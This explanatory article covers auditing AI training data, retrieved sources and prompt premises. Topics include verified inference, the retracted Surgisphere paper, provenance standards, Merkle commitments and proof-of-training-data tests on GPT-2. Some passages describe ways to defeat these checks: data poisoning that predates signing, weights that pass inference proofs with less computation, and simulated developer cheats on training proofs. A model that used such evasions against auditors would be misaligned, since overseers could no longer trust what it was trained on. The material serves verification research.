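# Auditing the inputs behind AI conclusions: training data, sources and stated premises

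## Why checking the reasoning is not enough

An audit of an AI system's inputs examines the data its developer trained it on, the documents it received with a question, and the assumptions a user told it to make. Other checks cover the steps between input and output. Cryptographers can prove that a particular model computed a particular answer, and software can test whether an answer follows from a set of rules. These checks don't establish whether the inputs are true, and an answer can follow logically from false inputs.

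### Valid and sound arguments

Logicians use two words to keep the quality of a piece of reasoning apart from the truth of what it starts from. A premise is a claim that a conclusion depends on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are also true. The following argument is valid:

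- All mammals live on land.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore, whales live on land.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. But the first line is false, so the argument is unsound. Rereading the step from premises to conclusion won't expose the error, because finding it requires evidence about whales. Validity depends on form alone. Pryor's *Vocabulary Describing Arguments* illustrates this with a valid argument from the premises that all cats are reptiles and that Bugs Bunny is a cat.

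If a valid argument's premises are true, its conclusion must be true. But a valid argument can reach a true conclusion from false premises, as explained in logic notes from Stanford University. With cows in place of whales, for example, the same false first line leads to a true conclusion. A false premise therefore removes the argument's support for its conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

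These definitions apply to deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion. Much of what AI systems produce is closer to prediction or a summary of evidence, where true premises make a conclusion likely at best. The premises and the reasoning still need separate checks.

The documentation for at least one commercial product conflates validity with soundness. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool that checks a chatbot's answers against a customer's policy, which the tool stores as formal rules. The AWS reference page *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding* describes a valid result as one whose claims are "definitively true" and follow logically from the premises. But valid reasoning guarantees true conclusions only if the premises are also true, which is what soundness requires. AWS's more carefully worded user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*,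 warns that the tool might accept a student's claim that a fake doctor's note entitles them to hand in homework late, if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

### How premises reach a conclusion

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of documents, the corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as example answers or specialist texts. The finished weights contain no index of the documents used in training.

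Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a question arrives, a search component fetches documents that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then predicts an answer from all of that input.

Premises can enter an AI system's answer through its training data, the sources it retrieves or the prompt. For example, an assistant that answers questions about drugs in a hospital may say that a certain drug can disturb the heart's rhythm because many documents in its training data say so. It may quote a death rate from a journal article that a retrieval tool supplied, and work out a dose for a 70-kilogram patient because a doctor typed in that weight. The weight is a stated assumption, and AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* uses "premises" in much this sense, for the context, assumptions or conditions that bear on a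 claim. One answer can combine all three kinds of premise, and its wording may not show where each claim came from. An audit of only the training data will miss a false article that the retrieval tool supplied, and an audit of only the prompt will miss a falsehood that the model learned in pretraining.

### What verified inference proves

Inference means running a trained model on an input. Verified inference is evidence that a stated model produced a given output from a given input. A customer might want this evidence because the company running the model could quietly substitute a smaller, cheaper one. But the company usually wants to keep its weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof meets both needs because it convinces the customer that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

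The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short cryptographic fingerprint that prevents it from swapping in other weights later. When the customer sends a prompt, the company returns an answer with a proof attached, which the customer's computer checks. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random challenges, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A company that cheats will almost certainly fail these challenges. Some operations, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities, are awkward to express as sums, so the company instead proves that the values it used appear in a table known to both sides.

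Proving that a model performed a computation takes much longer than checking the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one forward pass, a single run of a 2,048-token text through a model with 13 billion parameters, takes under 15 minutes. The figure comes from *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), where the proof took 803 seconds to produce on one graphics processor and 3.95 seconds to check, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds. Proving can also take longer than this. When Xia and colleagues timed a public release of the same software on a model about half the size, their measurement of one layer extrapolated to roughly 25.5 minutes for the whole model. They had different hardware and reworked code, and they offer the number as context rather than as a failed replication.

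Newer methods may change these requirements considerably. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that, by its own account, supports a model of 671 billion parameters while keeping proof size and checking time constant. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up some cryptographic strength for speed. Its method commits to the record of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model in the paper's own tests. However, the newer method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and the method relies on assumptions about how the model's internal values behave.

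A more efficient proof would still certify the same thing. When Sun and colleagues describe the result as "accurate", they mean accurate in relation to the prompt and the hidden model. In their leading example, a law-enforcement agency queries a model to find out whether it produces illegal output, including untrue statements, and the proof rules out tampering with the text. The proof may well be valid even when the output is false, and the agency would then have good evidence that the model produced it.

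Cryptographers use "soundness" in their own sense, which can cause confusion here. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, define a proof system as sound if no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement. Here, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. A proof can be sound in that sense even when the model's answer rests on an unsound argument. The proof also establishes less about the model than it appears to. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can keep a model's published design and parameter count but choose weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof will still pass.

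### The Surgisphere case

A well-known medical paper failed in 2020 because of the data it started from. *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), published in *The Lancet* on 22 May, reported on 96,032 hospital patients with COVID-19. The records came from 671 hospitals on six continents, through a registry owned by a company called Surgisphere. Of the patients, 14,888 had received the malaria drug chloroquine or its relative hydroxychloroquine, with or without a macrolide, a class of antibiotic. In the comparison group of 81,144 patients, 9.3% died in hospital, compared with 18.0% of those on hydroxychloroquine alone and 23.8% of those on hydroxychloroquine with a macrolide. After adjustment for age, existing illness, severity and other factors, all four treatment groups still had a higher risk of death.

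The paper also gave reasons to trust its data, citing automated transfers that captured all the records of each participating institution, "verifiable source documentation", and certification of the registry's procedures under two international standards, ISO 9001 and ISO 27001. The article had passed peer review, as *Open science saves lives* notes, although the underlying data were not public. It appeared in *The Lancet*, and Masquelet (2025) remarks in *Misconduct in science and medicine* that readers trust any article in that journal from the outset. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused clinical trials of the drug because of the findings, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*.

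Other researchers soon questioned the data, and on 2 June the journal published an expression of concern. The authors outside the company arranged an independent review, to which Sapan Desai, Surgisphere's founder and a co-author, agreed. The reviewers were to establish where the database's contents came from, confirm that it was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere, citing client agreements and confidentiality, would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of its ISO audit. The reviewers withdrew without completing any of these tasks. In the notice of 5 June, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, which Desai did not sign, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that "we can no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

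The notice records only that nobody independent could find out whether the data were false. A perfect rerun of the statistics would have confirmed the arithmetic, but not that the rows in the database described real patients.

*COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that on the day of the retraction, the investigators of RECOVERY, a clinical trial that had tested hydroxychloroquine, announced that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospitalized patients. *The Lancet* paper had also found no benefit, so that part of its conclusion agreed with sound evidence even though the paper's own evidence could no longer support it. The trial's finding of no benefit did not support the paper's further claim that the drugs were associated with substantially more deaths. RECOVERY also shows that auditing the inputs is only one way to establish a conclusion. When someone can test the conclusion itself, the history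 of an earlier dataset may no longer matter.

Surgisphere's data also appeared in other papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published a study based on them on 1 May, which its authors also retracted. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes an April preprint that used the same database and reported deaths in 0.7% of patients who took ivermectin and 18.6% of those who did not. Because these papers all relied on the same registry, agreement among them could not independently confirm its quality.

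Suppose a pharmacist had put *The Lancet* paper into an AI system on 25 May 2020 and asked about the drug's risks. The pharmacist would have had no good reason to believe the figures in the answer, even if it reported the 18.0% and the 9.3% correctly and a proof of inference showed that the stated model had produced it from the exact file the journal published.

### The argument under test

Some proposals for AI assurance would extend proof from a single answer back to the data. Balan and colleagues describe six stages: raw data, data preparation, training, evaluation, inference, and the later removal of data from a model. Cryptographic proofs would show that each stage's inputs were the previous stage's outputs. They knew of no complete implementation in 2025, but suggested that such proofs could let people verify the "provenance and correctness" of AI output. But the main check on raw data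 is whether items are authentic, for instance by verifying their digital signatures, and *The Lancet* paper was authentic. Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* distinguishes proof of a model's identity from the accuracy of its answers, but it also suggests that confirming that a topic was in the training data can increase confidence in a response.

The step from audited data to a trustworthy conclusion needs several premises of its own. Written out in full, the argument runs:

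1. The data are identified and unaltered.
2. The developer trained the model on those data and no others.
3. What the data say is accurate.
4. The conclusion depends on them in a way that carries accuracy over.
5. What the system was given at the time of use is accurate too.

Therefore, users can trust the conclusion.

The first two premises concern whether the dataset an auditor examined is the one that shaped the model, not whether its contents are true. Without them, a finding of accuracy might apply to the wrong documents. The link from data to conclusion needs its own premise because training is not deduction, so accurate documents do not guarantee an accurate output. Each premise requires a different kind of evidence.

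To check that the data is what it is claimed to be, an auditor needs a record of where each item came from, who handled it and what they changed, and a way to detect later alterations. Surgisphere's client contracts might have been part of such a record.

Evidence that a model was trained on certain documents and no others has to tie the model's weights to those documents. An auditor would also need grounds for believing that the developer's declaration is complete, including the fine-tuning data, because a developer could prove that it trained on a million declared documents without disclosing one more.

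Checking a dataset's accuracy requires evidence from outside the dataset. Careful reading can expose contradictions and implausible numbers, but to confirm whether a patient died, someone has to ask the hospital. A corpus that covers every subject would have to be checked against evidence from many sources, and experts disagree on some questions.

To show that a conclusion is properly based on accurate data, an auditor would need to know which training material contributed to it and whether the model combined that material without introducing errors. Project VAIL lists invented references and distorted summaries of real ones among the ways models fail. A model can make either error even if every document in its training corpus is correct.

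Material supplied at the time of use needs to be checked against outside facts, just as training data does, but there are usually far fewer documents to check and far less time. A stated assumption may need no defence while the user is only exploring what would follow from it. But anyone who acts on the answer needs evidence that the assumption is true in the case at hand, for example that the patient weighs 70 kilograms.

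## Origin and integrity: provenance records and cryptographic commitments

The argument's opening premise, that the data are identified and unaltered, combines two properties. A document's origin is who made it, when, and from what earlier material. A document has integrity if nobody has changed it since a given moment. A document can have a known origin and integrity and still make false claims.

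Suppose that 43 patients died at a hospital in March, and that a training corpus contains one of these reports:

| Report in the corpus | Origin known | Unaltered | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own file, which gives 40 deaths because a clerk overlooked three | Yes | Yes | No |
| An archive's untouched copy of an anonymous forgery, which gives 30 | No | Yes | No |
| A news site's copy, correctly credited to the hospital, which gives 4 because software dropped a digit | Yes | No | No |
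| An anonymous retyping of the hospital's file, in which someone corrected 40 to 43 | No | No | Yes |

An auditor can establish a figure's origin and integrity without knowing whether the figure is right. The same gap exists with oracles, which fetch data from the web for a program to use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining in New York.

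### Records of origin

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). The model builds them from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a web page or a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

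The record for the hospital's report might begin with the hospital as the agent and the report as an entity. It could then show that a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, fetched the report on 3 May and saved a copy, which is a second entity. The developer's filtering software then removed the menus and adverts from that copy and wrote the cleaned text into the corpus. In PROV, the cleaned text is a derivation of the downloaded copy. A process can use an entity without its output being derived from that entity. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, if a filter reads millions of pages and discards them, the finished corpus does not derive from those pages.

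PROV does not specify how whoever writes a provenance record should establish that one thing derives from another. It also allows entities to be imaginary. A record can therefore conform fully to the PROV model and still describe a hospital survey that nobody carried out.

PROV is a general vocabulary, and other schemes add signatures or prescribe which facts to record. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reviewed the main schemes and concluded that no complete system for data provenance existed. One scheme, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a partnership between Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other corporations. A Content Credential is a statement about a file. It contains a hash (a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents) and a digital signature that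 only the holder of a secret key could have made.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies these credentials to training data. A single credential can cover a dataset that fits in one file. For a larger dataset, a top-level credential lists the location and hash of each file. Text and binary datasets have no place to embed a credential, so the credential goes in a separate "sidecar" file. The credential of a fine-tuned model can list the original model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients.

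The guidance presents credentials as a defence against poisoning, in which an attacker places or alters training data to change a model's behaviour. A credential can expose changes an attacker makes after signing. But if the attacker edited a web page before the crawler fetched it, the signed hash matches the edited page. A signature also does not establish that data is true, so Longpre and colleagues overstate what authenticity techniques do when they write that these "only authenticate the source or veracity of the data".

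The guidance's sample code describes a model for finding brain tumours, with one file for the network's structure and another for its parameters. It gives the same hash for both files and for the training dataset, a mistake that anyone checking real files against those hashes would notice. It also swaps the format labels of the two model files, so the structure file, which should be XML text, is labelled as binary data. The code is only illustrative, but a hash check on the files wouldn't catch the wrong labels, and a signature would preserve them.

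The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, worked with 19 corporations, including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer, on a standard set of facts to record about a dataset. Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, lists its eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The standards organization OASIS (2025) announced on 6 March 2025 that a new committee would develop the Alliance's version 1.0.0 into a formal technical standard. OASIS (2026) reported that the committee approved a draft with six votes, one more than it needed, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) asked for public comments by 12 June 2026. The invitation describes the scheme as a way to track the quality of data as well as their origin, but accuracy is not one of the eight areas,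 so whoever fills in the metadata would still need another way to find out whether the data are accurate.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers log the sources, collection method and licence of each part of a corpus. The log should also cover the rules for filtering data and removing duplicates, any exceptions the organization granted for particular sources, and the dataset versions used in training.

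### The Data Provenance Initiative's audits

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined how well provenance information survives in practice. The volunteer researchers audited 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. Experts chose the collections because developers used them widely, so they are not a random sample.

For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences reported in its documentation and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers share or look up datasets. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether each allowed commercial use, and applied the strictest when a dataset had several. They counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing models from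 its output, as a non-commercial licence, but acknowledged that this is disputable.

The websites showed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. After tracing each dataset back to its creators, the annotators still found no licence for 31%.

| Website | Datasets with no licence shown | Datasets for which the website was too permissive | Displayed licences in a different category from the audit's |
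|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 33% (170 of 519) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 54% (309 of 569) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 14% (81 of 559) |

The "too permissive" figures include datasets whose restrictive licence the website did not show. On GitHub, these account for 374 of the 544 cases. The last column, calculated from the audit's published counts, covers only the licences that a website displayed. On this measure, Papers with Code was much more reliable than Hugging Face. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook the code licence in a GitHub repository for the data licence.

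The annotators also read about 500 academic papers to find where the datasets' text came from, because large collections tend to cite papers without compiling the original sources. Wikipedia was a source for about 15% of the datasets. For 7%, the annotators could trace the text only to undisclosed web pages.

The group's later paper, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets, 3,717 of them text, and compared their licences with the terms attached to their sources. By token count, 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources, often because a model from OpenAI or another company with similar terms had generated the text. For 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours, the dataset had a permissive licence or none,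 but a source was restricted.

A wrong licence does not make a dataset's contents false, but the audits show how poorly origins can be recorded. A licence is a short label with legal consequences, so people have good reason to record it correctly, yet popular websites still lost or garbled it. Less visible facts about origin are probably recorded no better. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced datasets for a type of training that rewards models for answers that software can check. It found that later datasets had reused much of two underlying sources without explicit attribution. Many developers do not even name their datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in metadata.

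Careful tracing can repair some of this damage. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, used the Initiative's tools to select task datasets by licence and original source. But tracing requires expert labour, which limits how many datasets the Initiative can cover. Language models might help reconstruct missing records, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that they may hallucinate them.

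### Hashes and commitments

Integrity is easier to check than origin. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256 function. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. SHA-256 is collision resistant, meaning that nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, although such files must exist.

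A developer can commit to a dataset by publishing its hash while keeping the data private. An auditor who later receives the dataset from the developer computes the hash again and compares it with the published one. A collision-resistant hash function makes the commitment binding, which means the developer can't substitute a different dataset with the same hash.

A commitment should also be hiding, meaning the published hash reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash doesn't guarantee this if outsiders can guess the contents. If a file contains only a patient's date of birth, for example, anyone can hash all 40,000 or so dates in the past 110 years and see which one matches. Adding a long random number, called a nonce, before hashing prevents this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's parameters. The developer reveals the nonce along with the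 data when the auditor needs to check the commitment.

A commitment protects data only against changes made after the commitment is published. If someone altered the data before then, the developer has committed to the altered version.

If the developer hashes the whole corpus as a single unit, an auditor needs the whole corpus to check anything. A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one document at a time. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash remains. The developer has to publish only this last hash, called the root.

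Consider a corpus of eight documents, A to H. To prove that document C is in it, the developer gives the auditor C and three hashes: the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. The auditor then:

1. hashes C and combines the result with the hash of D
2. combines that result with the hash for A and B
3. combines that result with the hash for E to H
4. compares the final result with the published root.

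If the developer had swapped C for another document, the final result would not match. This evidence is called an inclusion proof, and it grows by only one hash each time the corpus doubles. A proof for a corpus of a billion documents (about 2³⁰) needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes, not counting the document itself. A trillion documents would need 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

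The developer has more work to do, because the hashes of a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes before any are paired, but it has to build the tree only once. With a flat list of hashes, an auditor would need all 32 gigabytes to confirm that one document was on the list the developer had committed to.

Small design details can weaken the guarantee. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one. A corpus of documents A, B and C then has the same root as a corpus of A, B, C and a second copy of C, so the root alone doesn't determine the number of documents. Publishing that number with the root solves this. Their tree also hashes documents without a nonce. In a corpus of A, B, C and D, an inclusion proof for C reveals the hash of D, which an outsider can use to confirm a guess about what D contains.

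### Proving that a document is absent

Someone may instead want proof that a corpus does not contain a document, such as a retracted paper. The developer can provide this if they sort the hashes before building the tree. They find the two neighbouring hashes that the retracted paper's hash would fall between, supply inclusion proofs for both, and show that they occupy consecutive positions, so nothing can lie between them. For a billion documents, the two proofs total at most 1,920 bytes. The auditor must also know that the whole list is sorted, because otherwise the developer could hide the paper elsewhere in it. Either someone inspects the list, or the developer provides a zero-knowledge proof that it is sorted.

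A proof of absence applies only to one exact sequence of bytes. Adding a space to a document, or converting it from PDF to plain text, gives it a new hash. So a developer could prove that *The Lancet*'s PDF of the hydroxychloroquine paper was absent from a corpus even if the corpus contained the paper's full text in another format and a hundred news stories about its findings.

Removing formatting before hashing lets developers catch copies of a document that differ only in formatting. To catch lightly edited copies, they can compare short runs of consecutive words and treat two documents as near-duplicates if they share enough of them. However, replacing every fifth word leaves no run of five words intact, and a paraphrase can repeat a false claim in new wording. Comparing hashes therefore can't show that the claim was absent from the training data, because that would require a reliable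 way to recognize it in any wording.

### Queries over hidden data

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer answer questions about a whole corpus without revealing it. In a system called ZkAudit, the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the data, and the auditor specifies a function to compute over them, such as a count of the documents from a particular website. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it came from the committed data. The proof has to cover both the count and the hashing that connects the documents to the commitment, since otherwise the developer could run the function on a dataset that looks better. The auditor learns only the count. As with proofs of inference, producing the proof takes far more computation than running the function itself.

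The function's answer can be wrong if the information it reads is wrong. For example, a developer could prove that every dataset in a collection was labeled on Hugging Face as permitting commercial use. But in the audit by Mahari and colleagues, annotators confirmed that label for only 176 of the 462 datasets that had it.

The same problem arises if the function is meant to measure accuracy. Suppose a developer runs a classifier, a model that sorts documents into accurate and inaccurate, and proves that every document in the corpus passed the classifier. The proof rules out that the developer skipped some documents or ignored the results, but it does not show that the classifier was right. If the developer began with a million false documents and the classifier caught 95% of them, 50,000 would remain in the corpus, and it would still be true that every document had passed.

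Someone can establish that the classifier catches 95% of false documents only by checking a sample against outside facts, and the sample must resemble the corpus. Judging whether the documents are accurate therefore depends on the classifier and the people who labelled its test data.

### The Surgisphere paper

Suppose a developer had used all these tools when adding the hydroxychloroquine paper to a corpus on 25 May 2020, three days after publication. The publisher's digital signature would have been valid, and the file's hash would have matched the published version. An inclusion proof would have confirmed that the paper was in the corpus. A search for retractions would have found nothing, since the authors did not retract it until June.

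A record of origin would also have looked complete. It could have named the authors, the journal and Surgisphere, and described the automated transfers of data from 671 hospitals. But that description came from the paper itself, and copying it into a standard format would not have added any evidence for it.

A stricter provenance record might have helped. If the developer had accepted hospital data only with a signature from each hospital that supplied it, Surgisphere would have had to produce those signatures, and an auditor could have checked them without seeing any patient records. The signatures would have provided independent evidence of where the data came from, which the reviewers tried and failed to obtain, though they would not have shown that every death was recorded correctly.

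### From a reliable source to an accurate statement

Provenance can greatly help people find and correct errors, though it doesn't establish truth by itself. It makes sources accountable by identifying someone who can answer questions. When researchers doubted the hydroxychloroquine figures, they could ask Surgisphere for its data because the paper named the company.

Records of origin also let a developer match retractions and corrections to particular documents. If the corpus keeps each article's permanent identifier, software can compare it with a public list of retractions. With records of derivation, it can also find other documents that relied on the same data. A link to Surgisphere's registry would have connected the *Lancet* paper with the *New England Journal of Medicine* study and the ivermectin preprint. This matching is most useful before training because, according to Longpre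 and colleagues' review of provenance schemes, methods for removing the influence of data from a finished model have limited reliability.

Knowing the source also helps readers to judge how far to believe a statement. W3C points out that people may trust data from a respected independent organization more than data from a lobby group. Allen and colleagues say that the trustworthiness of a source can often serve as a strong proxy for the trustworthiness of its data. Written out, the inference is:

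1. The source made this statement.
2. The copy at hand is unaltered.
3. The source's statements of this kind are usually accurate.
4. There is no particular reason to think that this statement is an exception.

Therefore, the statement is probably accurate.

Provenance records and commitments provide evidence for the first two lines. The third requires a track record on similar statements that someone has checked against outside facts. A university's record in physics is poor evidence for its press office's account of a nutrition study. The fourth line fails if the source had a motive to mislead or no access to the facts, or if better evidence contradicts the statement.

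People often judge sources by reputation instead of track record. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals for scoring how far to trust a source. These signals may correlate with accuracy, but they don't measure it. A false paper can attract many citations, including from authors who dispute it.

Even a reliable source is sometimes wrong, and the chance of an error grows with the number of statements taken from it. If a source is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 20 of its statements are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A long report built on such statements is therefore likely to contain an error, even though each statement is credible on its own.

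Readers also need to consider the right source. Those who believed the hydroxychloroquine paper because it appeared in *The Lancet* were relying on the track record of a journal that had not collected the data. They needed evidence about Surgisphere's track record with hospital data on that scale. If a figure passes from a hospital to a registry to a research team, and each handles it correctly 90% of the time, it comes through all three correctly about 73% of the time, again assuming independent errors. A provenance record shows which organizations handled the data, so readers can ask about each one.

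A record's origin gives the most reason to trust it when the source observed the facts directly, others regularly test the source's work, and the source publishes corrections. A national weather service's temperature readings can meet all these conditions. The service runs its own thermometers and can compare neighbouring stations to find a faulty one. If a corpus contains one of these readings unaltered, with its station and date, a reader has good reason to believe it.

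## Proving which data a model was trained on

A commitment fixes the contents of a dataset, but it doesn't connect the dataset to any model. A developer could publish the root of a cleaned corpus, train the model on something else, and show an auditor the clean corpus. The argument's second premise, that the developer trained the model on those data and no others, therefore needs separate evidence. A cooperative developer can supply it in several ways, but most of them are much better at confirming that declared data were used than at ruling out undeclared data.

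The simplest method is a log. In the scheme by Xu and colleagues, the developer's log begins with commitments to the dataset and the model's starting parameters. The entries form a chain of hashes, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. An auditor can replay the chain and check that it ends at the finished model. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not prove that the training was done correctly. The developer writes every entry, so it could make up a training run and record it consistently.

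### What the proof has to show

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a checker that particular weights resulted from training on a particular dataset. They built on proof of learning, a 2021 method for settling who owns a model. The owner shows intermediate versions of the model from the training run, which someone who stole only the finished weights wouldn't have. Proof of learning has to defeat only cheats who use less computation than the original run. A developer with something to hide might use more, so a proof of training data has to withstand any computationally feasible attack.

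The formal definition has two parts. Let D\* be the real training data, W\* the resulting weights, M\* the settings of the run (such as how far each step adjusts the weights), and J\* the evidence the developer saved along the way. The checker's test has to accept a true account almost every time:

Pr[test accepts (D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₁

It also has to reject any false account (D, M, J) of the same weights that someone could feasibly construct, where D is not the real dataset:

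Pr[test rejects (D, M, J, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ are error probabilities well below one half. The second requirement is very strict, because D differs from D\* even if the developer leaves out only one document.

Choi and colleagues break the task into two conditions. Uniqueness means the developer can't find a second dataset that would have produced the same weights through honest training. Faithfulness means the checker can detect saved evidence that could not have come from training on the declared data. Without constraints on what counts as an acceptable training run, a developer could easily forge a proof, for example by claiming that the "random" starting weights happened to be the finished ones.

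The checker could in principle repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Two runs also never end at exactly the same weights, because of tiny differences in how hardware rounds numbers. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests that need less computation. They describe these tests as heuristic rather than provably correct.

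### How the protocol works

Developers routinely save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals during a large training run. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. The developer gives the checker all the checkpoints, the training data and the settings.

To make the account unique, the developer must derive the run's randomness from the data. It hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a number r of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed, s:

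s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ joins two strings. The number r lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document produces different starting weights and a completely different order.

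This blocks two known forgeries. The developer can't pick starting weights that are close to the final ones. It also can't invent or reorder documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because a document's effect depends on the weights when the model reaches it, and the developer doesn't know those weights when it chooses the documents.

A second test uses the fact that a model temporarily fits the documents it has just been trained on. A model's loss on a document is low if it assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. Choi and colleagues measure how far a model with weights W has memorized a document d by comparing its losses:

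M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

The developer kept the held-out documents out of training. Suppose a checkpoint's average loss on them is 3.20 and its loss on d is 3.05, so M is 0.15. If M was only 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, the increase of 0.14 suggests that the model was trained on d in between. One document is weak evidence, but a checker can average over many. In the experiments, memorization was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after a document's segment and then gradually faded.

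The same measurements can show whether the developer skipped documents that it claims to have used. The checker sets a threshold at the 10th percentile of the increases for held-out documents. Documents used in the segment should rarely fall below this threshold, whereas about 10% of skipped documents will. If 2% of the segment's declared documents fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the declared documents (2% divided by 10%).

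The third test is retraining. The checker loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, trains on the declared documents in the declared order, and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the checker divides the distance between the two sets of weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is small enough.

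### Tests on GPT-2

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated four ways to cheat.

| Method | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, which hides the second run's earlier data | An unusually large jump in the weights, and no lasting memorization of documents from before the join |
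| Interpolation | Fills the jump with invented checkpoints that blend the two runs | No memorization peak at the invented checkpoints |
| Subtraction | Claims to have used documents that it skipped | Too many declared documents with a low increase in memorization |
| Addition | Trains on undeclared documents as well as the declared ones | Retraining the affected segment |

The subtraction test worked even when the developer skipped only 5% of a segment. Addition was harder to detect. The researchers tried adding 50% more web text to a single segment and, in a separate version, 5% computer code from GitHub. The memorization test, run on 1% of the documents, found nothing unusual in either case, because a checker can't test documents it doesn't know about. The weights did move further than usual in the affected segment, so a checker would have known where to look, and retraining then exposed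 the extra data. A developer could try to hide the unusual movement by skipping as many declared documents as it added, but would then risk failing the subtraction test.

The memorization effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million, and it seemed to weaken near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

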